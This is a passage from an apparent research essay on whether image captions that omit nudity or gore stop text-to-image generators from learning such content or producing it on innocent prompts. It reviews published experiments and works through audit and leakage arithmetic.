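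Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite captioned each of the flagged photographs, but nobody appears to have reported what those captions contain. LlavaGuard alone flagged about 14,000 photographs, and a few people could read several hundred of the captions in a day or two.

The paper on PixelProse, *From Pixels to Prose*, does compare old and new captions for the same images, although its purpose was to show that the new ones were cleaner. The dataset has about 16 million web images with captions by an earlier Google model, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. The images came from collections whose makers had already filtered out sexual material. The researchers removed 92 images that matched a database of known child abuse material, though they thought these were probably false matches, and Google's service blocked a narrow class of severe content. They then ran a program that detects toxic language over both sets of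 captions:

| | Original web captions | New captions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic in any way | 0.75% | 0.13% |
| Obscene | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.04% | 0.01% |

The researchers flagged the 0.13% and concluded that the dataset was "well suited for training generative models with low risk of harmful outputs". The table can't support that conclusion because it covers only the text. Removing an explicit caption improves the toxicity score even if the photograph stays in the dataset.

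The table doesn't show that this happened, either. Text attached to web images includes insults, spam and search terms that have little to do with the picture, and a captioner that just described the image would remove those too. The new captions average about 500 characters, against 100 for the old ones, so they had more room to mention any nudity. For some images, the instruction also included the original web text, so the captioner could have kept its explicit words. Someone would have to look at the images behind the roughly 6,500 web captions that the program marked as sexually explicit to tell whether the captioner dropped irrelevant text or left out sexual content that was in the picture.

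### How to calculate a rate

An audit can estimate the share of sanitized captions with simple arithmetic. In an invented example, a classifier flags 12,000 of a dataset's 1,000,000 images as explicit. People check a random sample of the flagged images and find that 80% are explicit, which implies about 9,600 explicit images among those flagged. A search of their captions finds 3,000 that name the explicit content. The other 6,600, or 69%, are sanitized.

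The result depends heavily on errors in the two tools. In this table, each row after the first changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Explicit images | Sanitized captions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9,600 | 6,600 | 69% |
| The auditor takes every flag as correct | 12,000 | 9,000 | 75% |
| Only 60% of flags are correct | 7,200 | 4,200 | 58% |
| The search overlooks 1,000 captions that do name the content | 9,600 | 5,600 | 58% |
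| The classifier missed 2,400 explicit images, all with sanitized captions | 12,000 | 9,000 | 75% |
| The classifier missed 2,400 explicit images, all with accurate captions | 12,000 | 6,600 | 55% |

False flags make captioners seem to leave out nudity and injury more often than they do. If a classifier wrongly flags a photograph of a beach volleyball match for nudity, an accurate caption that doesn't mention nudity counts as sanitized. Adding classifiers to catch more explicit images usually produces more false flags too. In the MONET sample, using all four classifiers instead of LlavaGuard alone flags about six and a half times as many photographs.

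Word searches count "nude heels" as nudity and miss captions that plainly describe an injury without using any word on the list. An auditor can avoid the search by having people read the captions of the sampled images. If 400 of 500 flagged images turn out to be explicit, and 275 of those 400 have sanitized captions, the estimate is again 69%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The same readers could record whether each caption omits the content, softens it or replaces it with something false, and could count nudity and injury separately.

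The images that the classifier missed are harder to audit. A captioner may well fail to recognize the same images, in which case an audit of only the flagged images understates the omission rate. If 2,400 explicit images are among the 988,000 that the classifier passed, a person checking at random would look at about 410 images to find each one, and about 41,000 to find a hundred. A second classifier can shorten the search by ranking the unflagged images, but the auditor would still need to check some from the bottom of the ranking, where both classifiers may have missed explicit images.

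## Whether a generator learns what its captions never name

When a captioner leaves nudity or a wound out of a caption, the generator still trains on the picture as it would on any other. It may learn to draw the content the caption omits, and it may learn a word for it, but the training error affects these two kinds of learning very differently.

### What the training error rewards

The squared error adds up the generator's mistakes at every point in the image. The caption is only one input to the generator's guess. The target is the noise, which covers a nude body as much as the bed underneath it. Bad guesses on the body add to the error even if the rest of the image is right, so training pushes the generator to get the body right whether or not the caption mentions it.

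A word, on the other hand, affects what the generator learns only if it helps the guess. A small calculation shows when it does. Take one point in the picture whose value is 1 if the person is nude and 0 if not, and suppose the noise is too heavy to tell. The best guess is then the share of matching images that are nude. Let r be the share of captions that contain some word, p the share of nudes among images captioned with the word, and q the share among the rest. Using the word lowers the average squared error by

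r(1 − r)(p − q)²

The saving is zero if no caption contains the word, and also if images with and without the word are equally often nude. In a training set where 1% of images are nude, it comes out like this:

| What the captioner does | Word | r | p | q | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names nudity every time | "nude" | 1% | 100% | 0% | 0.0099 |
| Names it one time in ten | "nude" | 0.1% | 100% | 0.9% | 0.00098 |
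| Never names it | "nude" | 0% | – | 1% | 0 |
| Writes the word on random captions | "nude" | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Calls every nude a bodysuit, in a set with as many real bodysuits | "bodysuit" | 2% | 50% | 0% | 0.0049 |

If the captioner names nudity in only one in ten images that show it, the word "nude" still appears only with nudes, so a perfect learner would get its meaning right. A real generator gets about a tenth of the training signal for the word that it would get if the captions always named nudity. In the last row, the generator learns the wrong word.

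A caption also helps the generator less when the noise is light, because the picture's content is still visible. *CLASP* (2026), which describes a way to teach a generator new objects, argues that a noisy photograph already shows where its subject is, so giving the generator the position adds no information. Words matter mostly in the noisier steps, where the generator settles the broad content of the picture.

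Generators also learn large visual differences faster than small ones. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) use the term "concept signal" for how much an image changes when one of its properties changes. They trained generators on simple coloured shapes and varied the contrast between red and blue, or the size difference between large and small shapes. The bigger the difference, the fewer training steps the generator needed before it could draw a new combination of properties correctly 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, a generator should learn a nude body that fills the frame sooner than a small cut on a hand, though nobody has measured this.

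### Red triangles without the word "red"

The same paper contains the closest controlled experiment on missing words. The generator draws 32-by-32-pixel images and receives a few numbers for colour and shape in place of a written caption. Park and colleagues trained it on red circles, blue circles and red triangles. (Their main text gives 2,048 images of each kind, while an appendix gives 1,000 for this experiment.) The training set contained no blue triangles, and the experiment tested whether the generator could draw one on request by combining what it had learned about blue things and about triangles.

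The researchers then blanked out the label "red" on some of the red triangles, varying the share from none to all, and left every other label unchanged. With no labels blanked, the generator drew blue triangles correctly. As the share rose, it first needed more training to do so, and then it got the colour wrong. When asked for a blue triangle, it drew a purple one and, with all the "red" labels blanked, a red one.

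The training error explains why. Every triangle without a colour label was red, so the generator learned that triangles are red by default, and this default competed with the request for blue. Park and colleagues sum up the pattern in an equation, in which the generator moves towards the lowest point of

((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

where z₁ is the colour it draws (0 for red, 1 for blue), z₂ is the shape (0 for circle, 1 for triangle), α is the percentage of labels blanked and s is 0.01. The lowest point is a blue triangle when α is 0, a purple one when α is 50 and a red one when α is 100. They assumed the straight-line shift and chose the equation to imitate the training curves, so it describes the drift without proving why it happens.

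At 50% blanking, the researchers trained five generators with different random starting points. After 2,000 steps, three still failed to draw a blue triangle from an ordinary request. When the researchers exaggerated the number for blue, accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 steps. Their procedure tries several strengths and reports the best, which slightly inflates the result. Even so, the generators could evidently draw blue triangles well before an ordinary request would produce one.

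Park and colleagues compare this to the distinction between competence and performance in cognitive science. A bilingual person may use only one language all day and still be competent in the other. They found a similar gap with photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They trained a generator on men with hats, men without hats and women without hats, then asked it for women with hats. After two million training steps, it drew the women without hats. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal representations directly, it drew the hats.

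The CelebA result shows that a failed prompt is weak evidence that a generator can't draw something. A developer who types "nude" and gets a clothed figure may be wrong to conclude that the generator never learned nudity. The result doesn't show what happens when captions leave something out, because all the CelebA labels were complete.

### How far the triangles resemble nude photographs

The experiment is milder than a fully sanitized training set in one respect. Even when the captions for all red triangles omitted the colour, the captions for red circles still named it, so the generator had plenty of chances to learn the word "red". The nearest real equivalent is a captioner that names nudity in paintings and statues but not in photographs.

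The triangle experiment is harsher in another respect, because every triangle in the training set was red, whereas most men lying on beds in web photographs are clothed. If the captioner omits the nudity and writes "a man lies on an unmade bed", a few nudes share that caption with many clothed men, and the generator should still produce mostly clothed men by default. The experiment is a better match for captions that use a euphemism. If a captioner reserves a phrase such as "an intimate, artistic study" for nudes, then nearly every image with that phrase is nude, just as every triangle was red. Adding "fully clothed" to the phrase might then work about as well as adding "blue" did.

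*CLASP* tests this on a small scale with real photographs. Its developers taught Stable Diffusion 1.5 ten new subjects from four to seven pictures each. One was a red backpack whose six captions all contained the word "red". After training on those captions, the generator drew a grey backpack for the prompt "a photo of backpack", because it had associated the colour with the word "red" rather than with "backpack". When the developers deleted "red" from the captions, the generator learned to associate the colour with the word "backpack" itself.

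The developers delete descriptive words such as "yellow rubber" from training captions so that the generator learns to produce the colour from the noun alone. They measured the effect as a change in similarity to the original photographs, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity rose by 0.054 for a backpack and by 0.124 for a duck toy whose captions had all said "yellow rubber". It hardly changed for a cat that only one caption in five had called fluffy, or for the seven subjects whose captions had named no such property. The comparison used only one training run for each version, but both gains are well above the 0.009 that the developers treat as noise. A captioner that avoids the word "nude" could accidentally have the same effect, teaching the generator to associate its euphemisms with nudity.

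Park and colleagues tested only whether a user could keep red out of a triangle by requesting blue. They did not report how the generator responded to "red triangle" after the blanking. A generator that draws red triangles by default would presumably satisfy that request without relying on the word "red".

The largest difference between the triangle experiment and a commercial generator is scale. The experiment used three kinds of picture, two colours and no text encoder. A commercial generator is trained on images of clothed people in thousands of settings, which should help it learn clothing separately from the setting. The experiment shows that missing labels can lead a model to associate an unnamed property with a harmless word, but the strength of this effect in a large generator is unknown.

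### When every caption leaves it out

If no caption names nudity, the generator should still draw it at some default rate, which users can't adjust by naming it in a prompt. If 30% of the dog pictures in the training data include a leash that no caption mentions, for example, about 30% of generated dog pictures should include one too. In principle the default rate matches the training data in this way, though it can drift in practice.

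Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Alphabet*, trained video generators on clips of coloured letters moving across a black background. They deleted every mention of one property, such as size, from otherwise complete captions, and trained four generators for each property with different random starting points. The generators still drew letters of every size, but not in the original proportions. The training data had equal numbers of small, medium and large letters. The average drift was equivalent to a split of about 45%, 27% and 27%. In a simpler version with a single property, it was closer to 80%, 10% and 10%, and each generator favoured a different size. (The percentages are conversions from the statistic that the researchers report.)

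In the simpler version, a generator trained without captions stayed close to the original mix. The drift therefore came from training with captions that omitted size, and it was far stronger for size than for colour or direction. The share of explicit images in a training set is thus only a rough guide to how often a generator will draw an unnamed concept such as nudity by default. Different training runs might produce generators that draw it more or less often than that share, for no reason the developer could see in the data.

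Deleting a word also has less effect when the rest of the caption implies it. When Zheng and colleagues removed the direction of movement from the captions, the generators still drew all directions about equally, because the captions still gave each letter's start and end points. A caption that says "a woman in the bath" or "a life-drawing class" can likewise imply nudity. The setting then partly substitutes for the word, though it may also produce nudity when the user wanted only the setting.

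Captions in LAION, the web collection that supplied much of Stable Diffusion's training data, rarely specify which way a person is walking. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) found "walking" in over 3.4 million of them, but "walking left" in 431 and "walking right" in 585. Stable Diffusion draws people walking in both directions but can't reliably follow a request for one of them. When the researchers adjusted its internal encoding of the prompt using 200 pictures of people walking left, many of the results hardly changed, and some people turned to the right. The paper suggests that the lack of such captions is the cause, which is plausible but hard to prove because the generator also has trouble with left and right in general.

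### When some captions name it

Most sanitizing is probably partial, since captioners name nudity in some photographs and not in others. Based on the table of savings, the word should keep its meaning. But real generators also have to combine it with things it wasn't paired with in training.

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, tested this with shapes that vary in colour, size and form, which gives eight combinations. They trained diffusion generators on four of them and tested all eight. Three of the new combinations differed from the nearest familiar one in one property, and the last differed in two. A classifier checked whether each picture had the requested properties:

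| What the generator received in training | Familiar combinations | New, one difference | New, two differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values for every property | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Descriptions in words | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Descriptions in words, some properties left out | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |

Leaving properties out of some descriptions did not reduce accuracy on familiar combinations. It lowered accuracy somewhat when one property was new and almost eliminated it when two were, though the latter result comes from a single combination. In a related test with simple labels, each missing 10% of the time, the generator typically produced a big red triangle when asked for a big blue one, because the red triangle was the closest match in its training data.

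For nudity, this suggests that text control would be uneven. In settings where the training captions are frank, users should be able to use the word "nude" to request nudity or to exclude it. But if most training images of steam baths show nudes with bland captions, a clothed person in a steam bath is a rare combination in the training data, and the generator may produce a nude even when a user asks for clothing. A developer who tested only common settings would conclude that the word works.

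The number of frank captions matters too. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues gradually reduced the number of training images with a given property, such as a red shape at the back, while keeping the captions complete. Prompts for that property worked well until it appeared in only about 1% of images, and then success fell sharply. They saw a similar drop with hats in CelebA. In these small datasets, 1% is a few hundred images.

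It isn't clear whether a generator needs a certain share of images or a certain number to learn a concept. Explicit images are often under 1% of a filtered web collection, and those with frank captions are rarer still, but 1% of a billion images is ten million. Even a large number doesn't guarantee that the generator learns the concept. Stable Diffusion struggled to draw a beaker, although about 52,000 LAION captions contain the word.

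### When only the text encoder knows the word

When captions are fully sanitized, most current generators are trained without the word "nude" in their captions, but their text encoders still represent its meaning. The argument that sanitized captions offer protection fails if the generator can use that representation.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested this directly with 16,000 CelebA photographs, half of them showing people with hats. They first wrote captions such as "a woman wearing a hat", then cut them to "a woman" or "a man" and trained new generators on the shortened captions. The text encoder, a small version of T5, had learned ordinary English beforehand and did not change during training, so it already knew the word "hat".

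The generators didn't benefit from that knowledge. When the researchers used the full description again, about 50% of the pictures matched it, as chance would give. With sex removed from the captions as well, the figure was about 25%. The generators evidently drew hats, but asking for one made no difference. With pairs of coloured shapes, the generators likewise got the named properties right, but got the unnamed ones right only about as often as chance.

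Adjusting the generators' internal representations helped only modestly. By contrast, Park and colleagues' CelebA generator, which had trained on complete labels, could draw women with hats once the researchers bypassed the prompt. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that captions help organize what a generator learns, and that without them it can't cleanly separate an unnamed property from everything else. If so, a generator trained on bland captions may often draw nudity without clearly representing it as a separate property.

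The hat result is the best evidence for the protection argument because it suggests that users who ask for something no caption names may get it no more often than users who don't. It also supports the hazard argument, since hats appeared in about half the pictures regardless of the prompt.

There are good reasons to expect more control in a large generator than in the hat generators. The hat generators trained only on "a woman" and "a man", or on empty captions, so they had seen no words related to hats that could give the new numbers a meaning. A commercial generator trains on "bare shoulders", "swimsuit", "marble Venus" and thousands of other phrases whose encoder numbers are close to those for "nude", so it may respond to "nude" as a mixture of them.

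The choice of encoder probably also matters. T5 learned from text alone, but CLIP learned by matching text with images, so its encoding of "nude" already reflects what nudes look like. Park and colleagues checked how CLIP encodes combinations of simple properties and found that the encodings form the corners of a cube, so changing one property moves the encoding in about the same direction whatever the other properties are. A generator that has learned to follow such directions for other words could partly follow a new one. In a large generator with a modern encoder, a word missing from the captions would probably have weak and erratic control over the image, somewhere between the hat result and the control an ordinary word has.

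Any protection from a missing word may also be temporary, because a word can be attached later to something a generator already draws.

### Missing details and false ones compared

The cases so far concern captions that leave words out. A captioner that writes "beige bodysuit" also adds a false detail, and most of the evidence suggests that false details harm a generator's ability to follow prompts more than omissions do.

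In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, short, correct captions did better than long, faulty ones, but not when only half the sentences in the long captions had errors. Those long captions scored 0.324, about the same as short captions with no errors (0.320). Extra detail can therefore make up for a moderate number of mistakes.

The effect also depended on the kind of detail. Putting errors in every sentence of the short captions cut the score for colour from 0.344 to 0.184, but the score for actions and other non-spatial relations only fell from 0.309 to 0.295. For positions such as left and right, the long captions full of errors scored higher (0.173) than the short correct ones (0.151). Colour is the closest of these to clothing, since both are visible properties of a particular object, so describing a bodysuit that isn't there is likely to be among the more harmful mistakes.

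Moving Alphabet allows a cleaner comparison, because the researchers generated the letters and knew every correct answer. They trained 35 generators on the same videos, varying the share of properties that the captions mentioned and the share of those that were correct. With perfect captions, the generators drew the requested colour 95% of the time. This fell to 39% when half of the properties were missing and the rest were right, and to 21% when half of the stated properties were wrong. Guessing among ten colours would be right about 10% of the time.

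Omission therefore did considerable harm, even though every colour the captions mentioned was correct. It also slowed training. Generators whose captions mentioned only 30% of properties needed at least twice as much computation to reach the same error as those with full captions, and some needed almost four times as much.

Damage from false details was harder to repair than damage from missing ones. After training on flawed captions, Zheng and colleagues trained the generators further on a small set of correct ones. Picture accuracy recovered completely when one property in ten had been missing, but when one in ten had been false, the best reported recovery was 55% of the loss, for scenes with a single letter. They attribute the difference to a generator learning nothing wrong from incomplete captions. Most of the heavier damage of either kind remained, with under 20% of the loss recovered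 once three properties in ten were missing.

These experiments used random errors, whereas a safety-tuned captioner is likely to repeat the same error. Random errors mostly weaken a word's effect. If "green" is applied to letters of every colour, the generator learns to rely on the word less. But a captioner that regularly describes nudes as wearing beige bodysuits gives "beige bodysuit" a consistent second meaning, as in the last row of the table of savings.

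## Whether explicit content appears on innocent prompts

A generator can learn to produce nudity from images whose captions never mention it, and may still almost never produce it on innocent prompts. The account of training above predicts how often such leakage should happen, and a few studies allow a rough check.

### How much leakage to expect

Suppose 20,000 training images carry the caption "a man lies on an unmade bed", and 19,000 of them show clothed men while 1,000 show nude men. Given that caption as a prompt, a generator that matches the training distribution exactly draws a nude man 5% of the time. If the captioner had mentioned the nudity in half of the nude images, the plain caption would cover 500 nudes among 19,500 images, and the rate would be 2.6%. If the captioner had mentioned it every time, the rate would be 0%.

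Guidance changes these numbers because it exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the chance of a nude divided by the chance of a clothed person. With guidance of strength w, where w = 1 means none,

guided odds = base odds × (caption odds ÷ base odds)^w

The base odds are those in the whole training set, and the caption odds are those among images with this caption. The formula is the earlier expression for guidance, rewritten for the case where there are only two kinds of image.

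If 1.2% of all training images are nude, the base odds are 0.012 ÷ 0.988, or 0.0121. The caption odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.0526, which is 4.33 times as high. With w = 3, guidance cubes that ratio to 81, and the guided odds are 0.99. The generator then draws about one nude for every clothed man, which raises the share of nudes from 5% to about 50%.

| Nude images with accurate captions | No guidance | w = 3 | w = 5 |
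|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Half | 2.6% | 11% | 37% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Guidance lowers the rate of nude outputs for a prompt if the training images with that caption include a smaller share of nudes than the whole set, and raises it if the share is larger. For example, if 0.5% of the images with some caption are nude, compared with 1.2% of the whole set, w = 3 cuts the rate to about 0.1%. Guidance should therefore lower the rate for most innocent prompts, such as those for dogs, kitchens or mountains.

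The formula assumes that nude images with the caption look like nude images without it, and likewise for clothed images, so the caption carries information only about nudity. This is false for men on beds, because the caption mostly indicates the bed. If the captioner writes the same sentence for nude and clothed men on beds, guidance pushes the picture towards beds without favoring nude men on beds over clothed ones. As with the leash that no caption mentions, the leak then stays near 5%. Real sampling also only approximates the formula, so the extreme figures for strong guidance shouldn't be taken literally.

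A caption therefore leaks much more if the captioner's choice of words depends on the nudity, as it does with a euphemism. Suppose the captioner writes "intimate" for 10% of nude images and 1% of clothed ones. About 11% of the images with that word are then nude, and with w = 3 the formula raises the share among generated images to 92%. Other words in a real prompt dilute the effect, so "an intimate dinner with grandparents" will probably produce an ordinary dinner scene. But leakage should be concentrated in prompts with phrases that captioners use as euphemisms, much as Park and colleagues' unlabelled triangles came out red, and rare elsewhere.

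### Varying the share of unsafe images

The most direct measurement comes from Friedrich and colleagues, who built seven training sets from the same pool of 7.94 million images. For the cleanest set, they removed all 96,000 images that their classifier had labelled unsafe. For two others, they added duplicates of the unsafe images, in equal numbers from each of the classifier's nine categories, until unsafe images made up 5% of one set and 9.6% of the other. They also drew smaller sets at random, and put all 96,000 unsafe images into one set of a million.

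On each set they trained a generator with 1.2 billion adjustable weights for 100,000 steps, keeping the other settings the same. They then made one picture for each of 10,000 prompts, and the classifier judged the results:

| Training images | Labelled unsafe | Unsafe pictures, all prompts | Flagged pictures, 1,000 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 16.6% | 12 |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 9 |
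| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% | 10 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 5 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 6 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 15 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 14 |

Nine in ten prompts tried to elicit unsafe content, so the third column mostly shows what happens when people ask for it. Unsafe output rises steeply when a small share of the training images is unsafe, then levels off as that share grows. A curve that Friedrich and colleagues fitted to the results reaches half its total rise when 1.2% of the images are unsafe, the same share as in the original pool.

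The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in the large set and 26.2% in the set of a million. In a further run with 0.6% unsafe images, training for twice as long, and so twice as often on those images, raised the rate of unsafe output only from 18.4% to 18.8%. These results fit the leakage calculation, which depends on the proportion of unsafe images under a caption, not their number.

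The main result also held up well. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but put the large training sets with 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe images in the same order. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the 0% and 1.2% runs with five random seeds for training and five for generating images. On average, 17.7% of outputs were unsafe with the 0% set and 21.8% with the 1.2% set. But individual results for the 0% set ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so a single training run can be misleading. A generator three times as large gave nearly the same rates as the original.

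### Nudity, violence and weapons

The unsafe images affected some kinds of output much more than others. This table gives each category's share of the 96,000 unsafe images, and then the share of all generated pictures that the classifier put in that category at three contamination rates:

| Category | Share of unsafe images | 0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
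| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Weapons and drugs were the largest group of unsafe images but added less than a percentage point to the output. Nudity added the most, and more than three-quarters of its increase came with the first 1.2%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a generator needs examples to learn what a nude body or a wound looks like, whereas humiliation depends more on context. Violence rose more slowly than nudity at first and kept rising. Gore may therefore behave differently from nudity, though many pictures in the violence category contain no gore.

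The figures combine results from safe and unsafe prompts. Friedrich and colleagues don't break down the pictures flagged on safe prompts by category, so those 5 to 15 pictures per generator could show nudity or kitchen knives, or could have been flagged by mistake.

### Unsafe pictures without unsafe training images

Removing every flagged image still left 16.6% of the output unsafe. To test whether this was because the classifier had missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four of their classifiers passed, which discarded another 14.7% of the pool. The unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. This supports their suspicion that the generator combines harmless parts into unsafe scenes.

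The text encoder accounts for some of the remainder, since the rate was lower with CLIP (14.7%) and lower still with Safe-CLIP. But the rate didn't fall when the researchers removed a single direction in the standard encoder's output that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. It was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error.

They also made 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts with the clean generator. None of the pictures was unsafe for 57% of the prompts, and all 16 were unsafe for 2%. For the other 40% or so, the result depended on the random noise each picture started from, so the same prompt could give a harmless picture on one try and an unsafe one on the next. Their main test made only one picture per prompt, so it gives little information about how often any particular safe prompt would fail.

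Further training on harmless pictures made the generators less safe. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers had passed, the clean generator's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues think the generator became better at drawing, so more of its attempts at unsafe scenes were realistic enough to count as unsafe. They report only the overall rate after fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether innocent prompts were affected.

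### What the safe prompts can and can't rule out

Friedrich and colleagues don't report checking whether the captions named the unsafe content, so the steady rate of about 1% on safe prompts can't directly show what bland captions do. The rate does rule out one extreme version of the hazard argument.

In the set of a million images with 9.6% contamination, nudity and sexual content together made up about 4% of the images. If no caption had marked this content, and the safe prompts had resembled the captions as a whole, the generator should have drawn nudity or sexual content for about 40 of the 1,000 safe prompts, on top of roughly 10 false alarms. The classifier flagged only 15 pictures, so either the captions often named the content or the captions of unsafe images were unlike the safe prompts.

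There is some reason to think the captions named the unsafe content. Unsafe training images raised unsafe output only when the prompt asked for something unsafe, so the prompt's wording evidently had some control over the content. In Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiment, where the captions never mentioned the hats in the images, asking for a hat made no difference. The comparison is imperfect because a large generator can get some control from its text encoder even if the captions are bland.

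Partial sanitizing could easily have gone undetected. If one in five of the captions for nudity and sexual content had been bland, the expected leak would have been about 0.8 percentage points, slightly less than a comparison of two generators can reliably detect. Pooling the six contaminated generators makes a small rise slightly easier to detect. The classifier flagged 59 of their 6,000 pictures, or 0.98%, against 1.2% for the clean generator. A standard calculation from these figures suggests that an average rise of more than about half a percentage point is unlikely, though four of the six generators had contamination rates of 5% or less.

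Leakage concentrated in prompts with euphemisms would be even harder to detect. If 5 of the 1,000 safe prompts contained a phrase that produced nudes half the time, the classifier would flag only two or three extra pictures. Guidance would keep explicit content out of most images from the other prompts. The paper doesn't state the guidance strength, which is needed to calculate the leakage.

In an additional run closer to the situation that worries critics of sanitized captions, Friedrich and colleagues trained a generator on about 1.5 million real photographs from MONET, with captions by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They first removed everything their main classifier flagged, but other classifiers still flagged about 5% of what remained. This generator produced unsafe images for 23.1% of all prompts, compared with 15.3% for one trained on about half as many AI-generated images that had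 passed the same main classifier. Bland captions are only one possible explanation, because real photographs differ from AI-generated images in many ways. The rate on safe prompts would be more informative, but the paper gives only the overall rate.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open generators released between late 2022 and early 2026, a period in which synthetic captions became standard. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year, but nudity stayed flat, which they attribute to developers filtering it more carefully than other content. If recaptioning has made unrequested nudity more common, the effect was too small to show up in this test, where most prompts asked for something unsafe.

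### Unrequested nudity and gore in other generators

Generators sometimes produce explicit or suggestive pictures that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early version that occasionally gave suggestive pictures for harmless prompts. One prompt asked for "an individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park", and another described a woman with her mouth wide open in shock. The problem affected pictures of both men and women but was most noticeable for women.

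The way DALL-E 3 was trained made explicit content on innocent prompts more likely. OpenAI had loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images, partly because they removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the generator less likely to draw women. As a result, more images with mild sexual content stayed in the training set, where 95% of the captions were synthetic.

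But OpenAI didn't trace the problem to captions, and captions that described sexual content plainly might not have prevented it. Much of the content was suggestive rather than explicit, and even an accurate caption for a picture of a woman in a low-cut dress may mention the dress without saying the picture is sexualized. The looser filters could have caused the problem even if no captions were sanitized.

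OpenAI gives no overall rate for the early version. At launch, prompts chosen to provoke suggestive pictures produced them 0.7% of the time. By then the system checked each finished picture and, if it looked suggestive, ran the prompt again while steering away from such images. The 0.7% is therefore the rate for the whole system, and the rate for the generator alone may have been higher.

In a broader study, Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, give a formal definition of pictures that are more harmful than their prompts. With H for a score of harmfulness, t for the prompt, i for the picture and τ for a margin that the tester chooses, harm amplification occurs when

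H(i) > H(t) + τ

The definition covers leakage, where the prompt is harmless, and also mildly suggestive prompts that produce pornography. To work out thresholds, Hao and colleagues ran 497,157 prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 with its safety filters off, generating four images for each. Their examples of sexual content came from prompts such as "black gay man" and a request for a photo of a model walking along a beach, seen from behind. Their violent examples came from prompts such as "person venting frustration", which produced a picture spattered with blood, and a request for "a completely normal human hand with nothing wrong with it at all".

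They then tried to identify the words responsible. A map of how each word influenced the picture linked the blood mainly to "frustration". For "black gay man", which produced a shirtless figure, the map was unclear, so they changed one word at a time and kept the same starting noise. Changing the race made little difference, but changing the sexual orientation made the picture much less sexual. This matches the leakage calculation, which predicts that an innocent word produces explicit content when the two often occurred together in training.

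Safety-tuned captioners can't be the cause in this case. Brack and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion began to use synthetic captions only with its third release, so version 2.1 was trained on web text. Web text can also fail to mention nudity in an image, and it can contain sexual slang that ties an ordinary word to pornography. Hao and colleagues leave the role of training data to future work.

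Their examples don't contradict the low rate on safe prompts that Friedrich and colleagues found. Half a million prompts with four pictures each give about two million pictures, so a rate of only 0.1% would produce 2,000 examples. The method that found these examples also can't give an overall rate, because it sets the threshold so that roughly the most harmful 5% of pictures from prompts of similar harmfulness count as amplified.

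Hao and colleagues compared pictures of men and women using 1,125 prompts and pictures from a public contest to find prompts that make generators fail. Pictures of women were significantly more likely than pictures of men to be more sexual than their prompts, but there was no significant difference for violence. These rates don't apply to ordinary use because contestants were looking for failures. The results suggest that an average over everyone can understate how often pictures of women are more sexual than their prompts.

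### A rate of 22%

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, a study of how generators depict beauty. They wrote prompts about appearance, such as "a man with a hooked nose" or "a woman with narrow lips", and gave them to two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite. For half of the pictures, a language model first expanded the prompt into a longer description. Sixty women who often used social media then rated 1,200 pictures, with three rating each one.

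Raters scored pictures for nudity or sexualization on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). About 56% of ratings were 1, and 22% were 4 or higher. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the two generators, or between original and expanded prompts. Prompts with unflattering descriptions tended to produce more sexualized pictures.

The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 1% on safe prompts. A person may give a 4 to an image of a shirtless man or a tight dress that a safety classifier would pass. Agreement among the raters was moderate, and Dinkar and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in what they find sexualized. Every prompt in their study also asked for a full-length realistic photograph of a person and described that person's body, wording that is most likely to resemble the captions of nude images. The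 general safe prompts in the other study didn't have to mention people.

Even so, some of the pictures showed outright nudity, which is hard to explain for F-Lite because its developers had trained it only on images marked safe for work. Dinkar and colleagues chose it for that reason, but they point out that nobody outside the development team knows how accurate those labels were for its 80 million images. Some nudes may have been wrongly marked safe and given bland captions, or the model may have produced nudity by combining features of images showing swimwear and bare shoulders. The researchers didn't examine the training data, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

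### Gender as a test of captions

None of these studies changed the captions while keeping the images the same. Brack and colleagues did, but they studied gender and filtered out nudity. They trained versions of the generator further on the same million images, using different captions for each version. With each version, they then generated 100 pictures of each of 150 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify a gender.

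| Captions used for further training | Men in the training images | Men in the captions | Men in the generated pictures |
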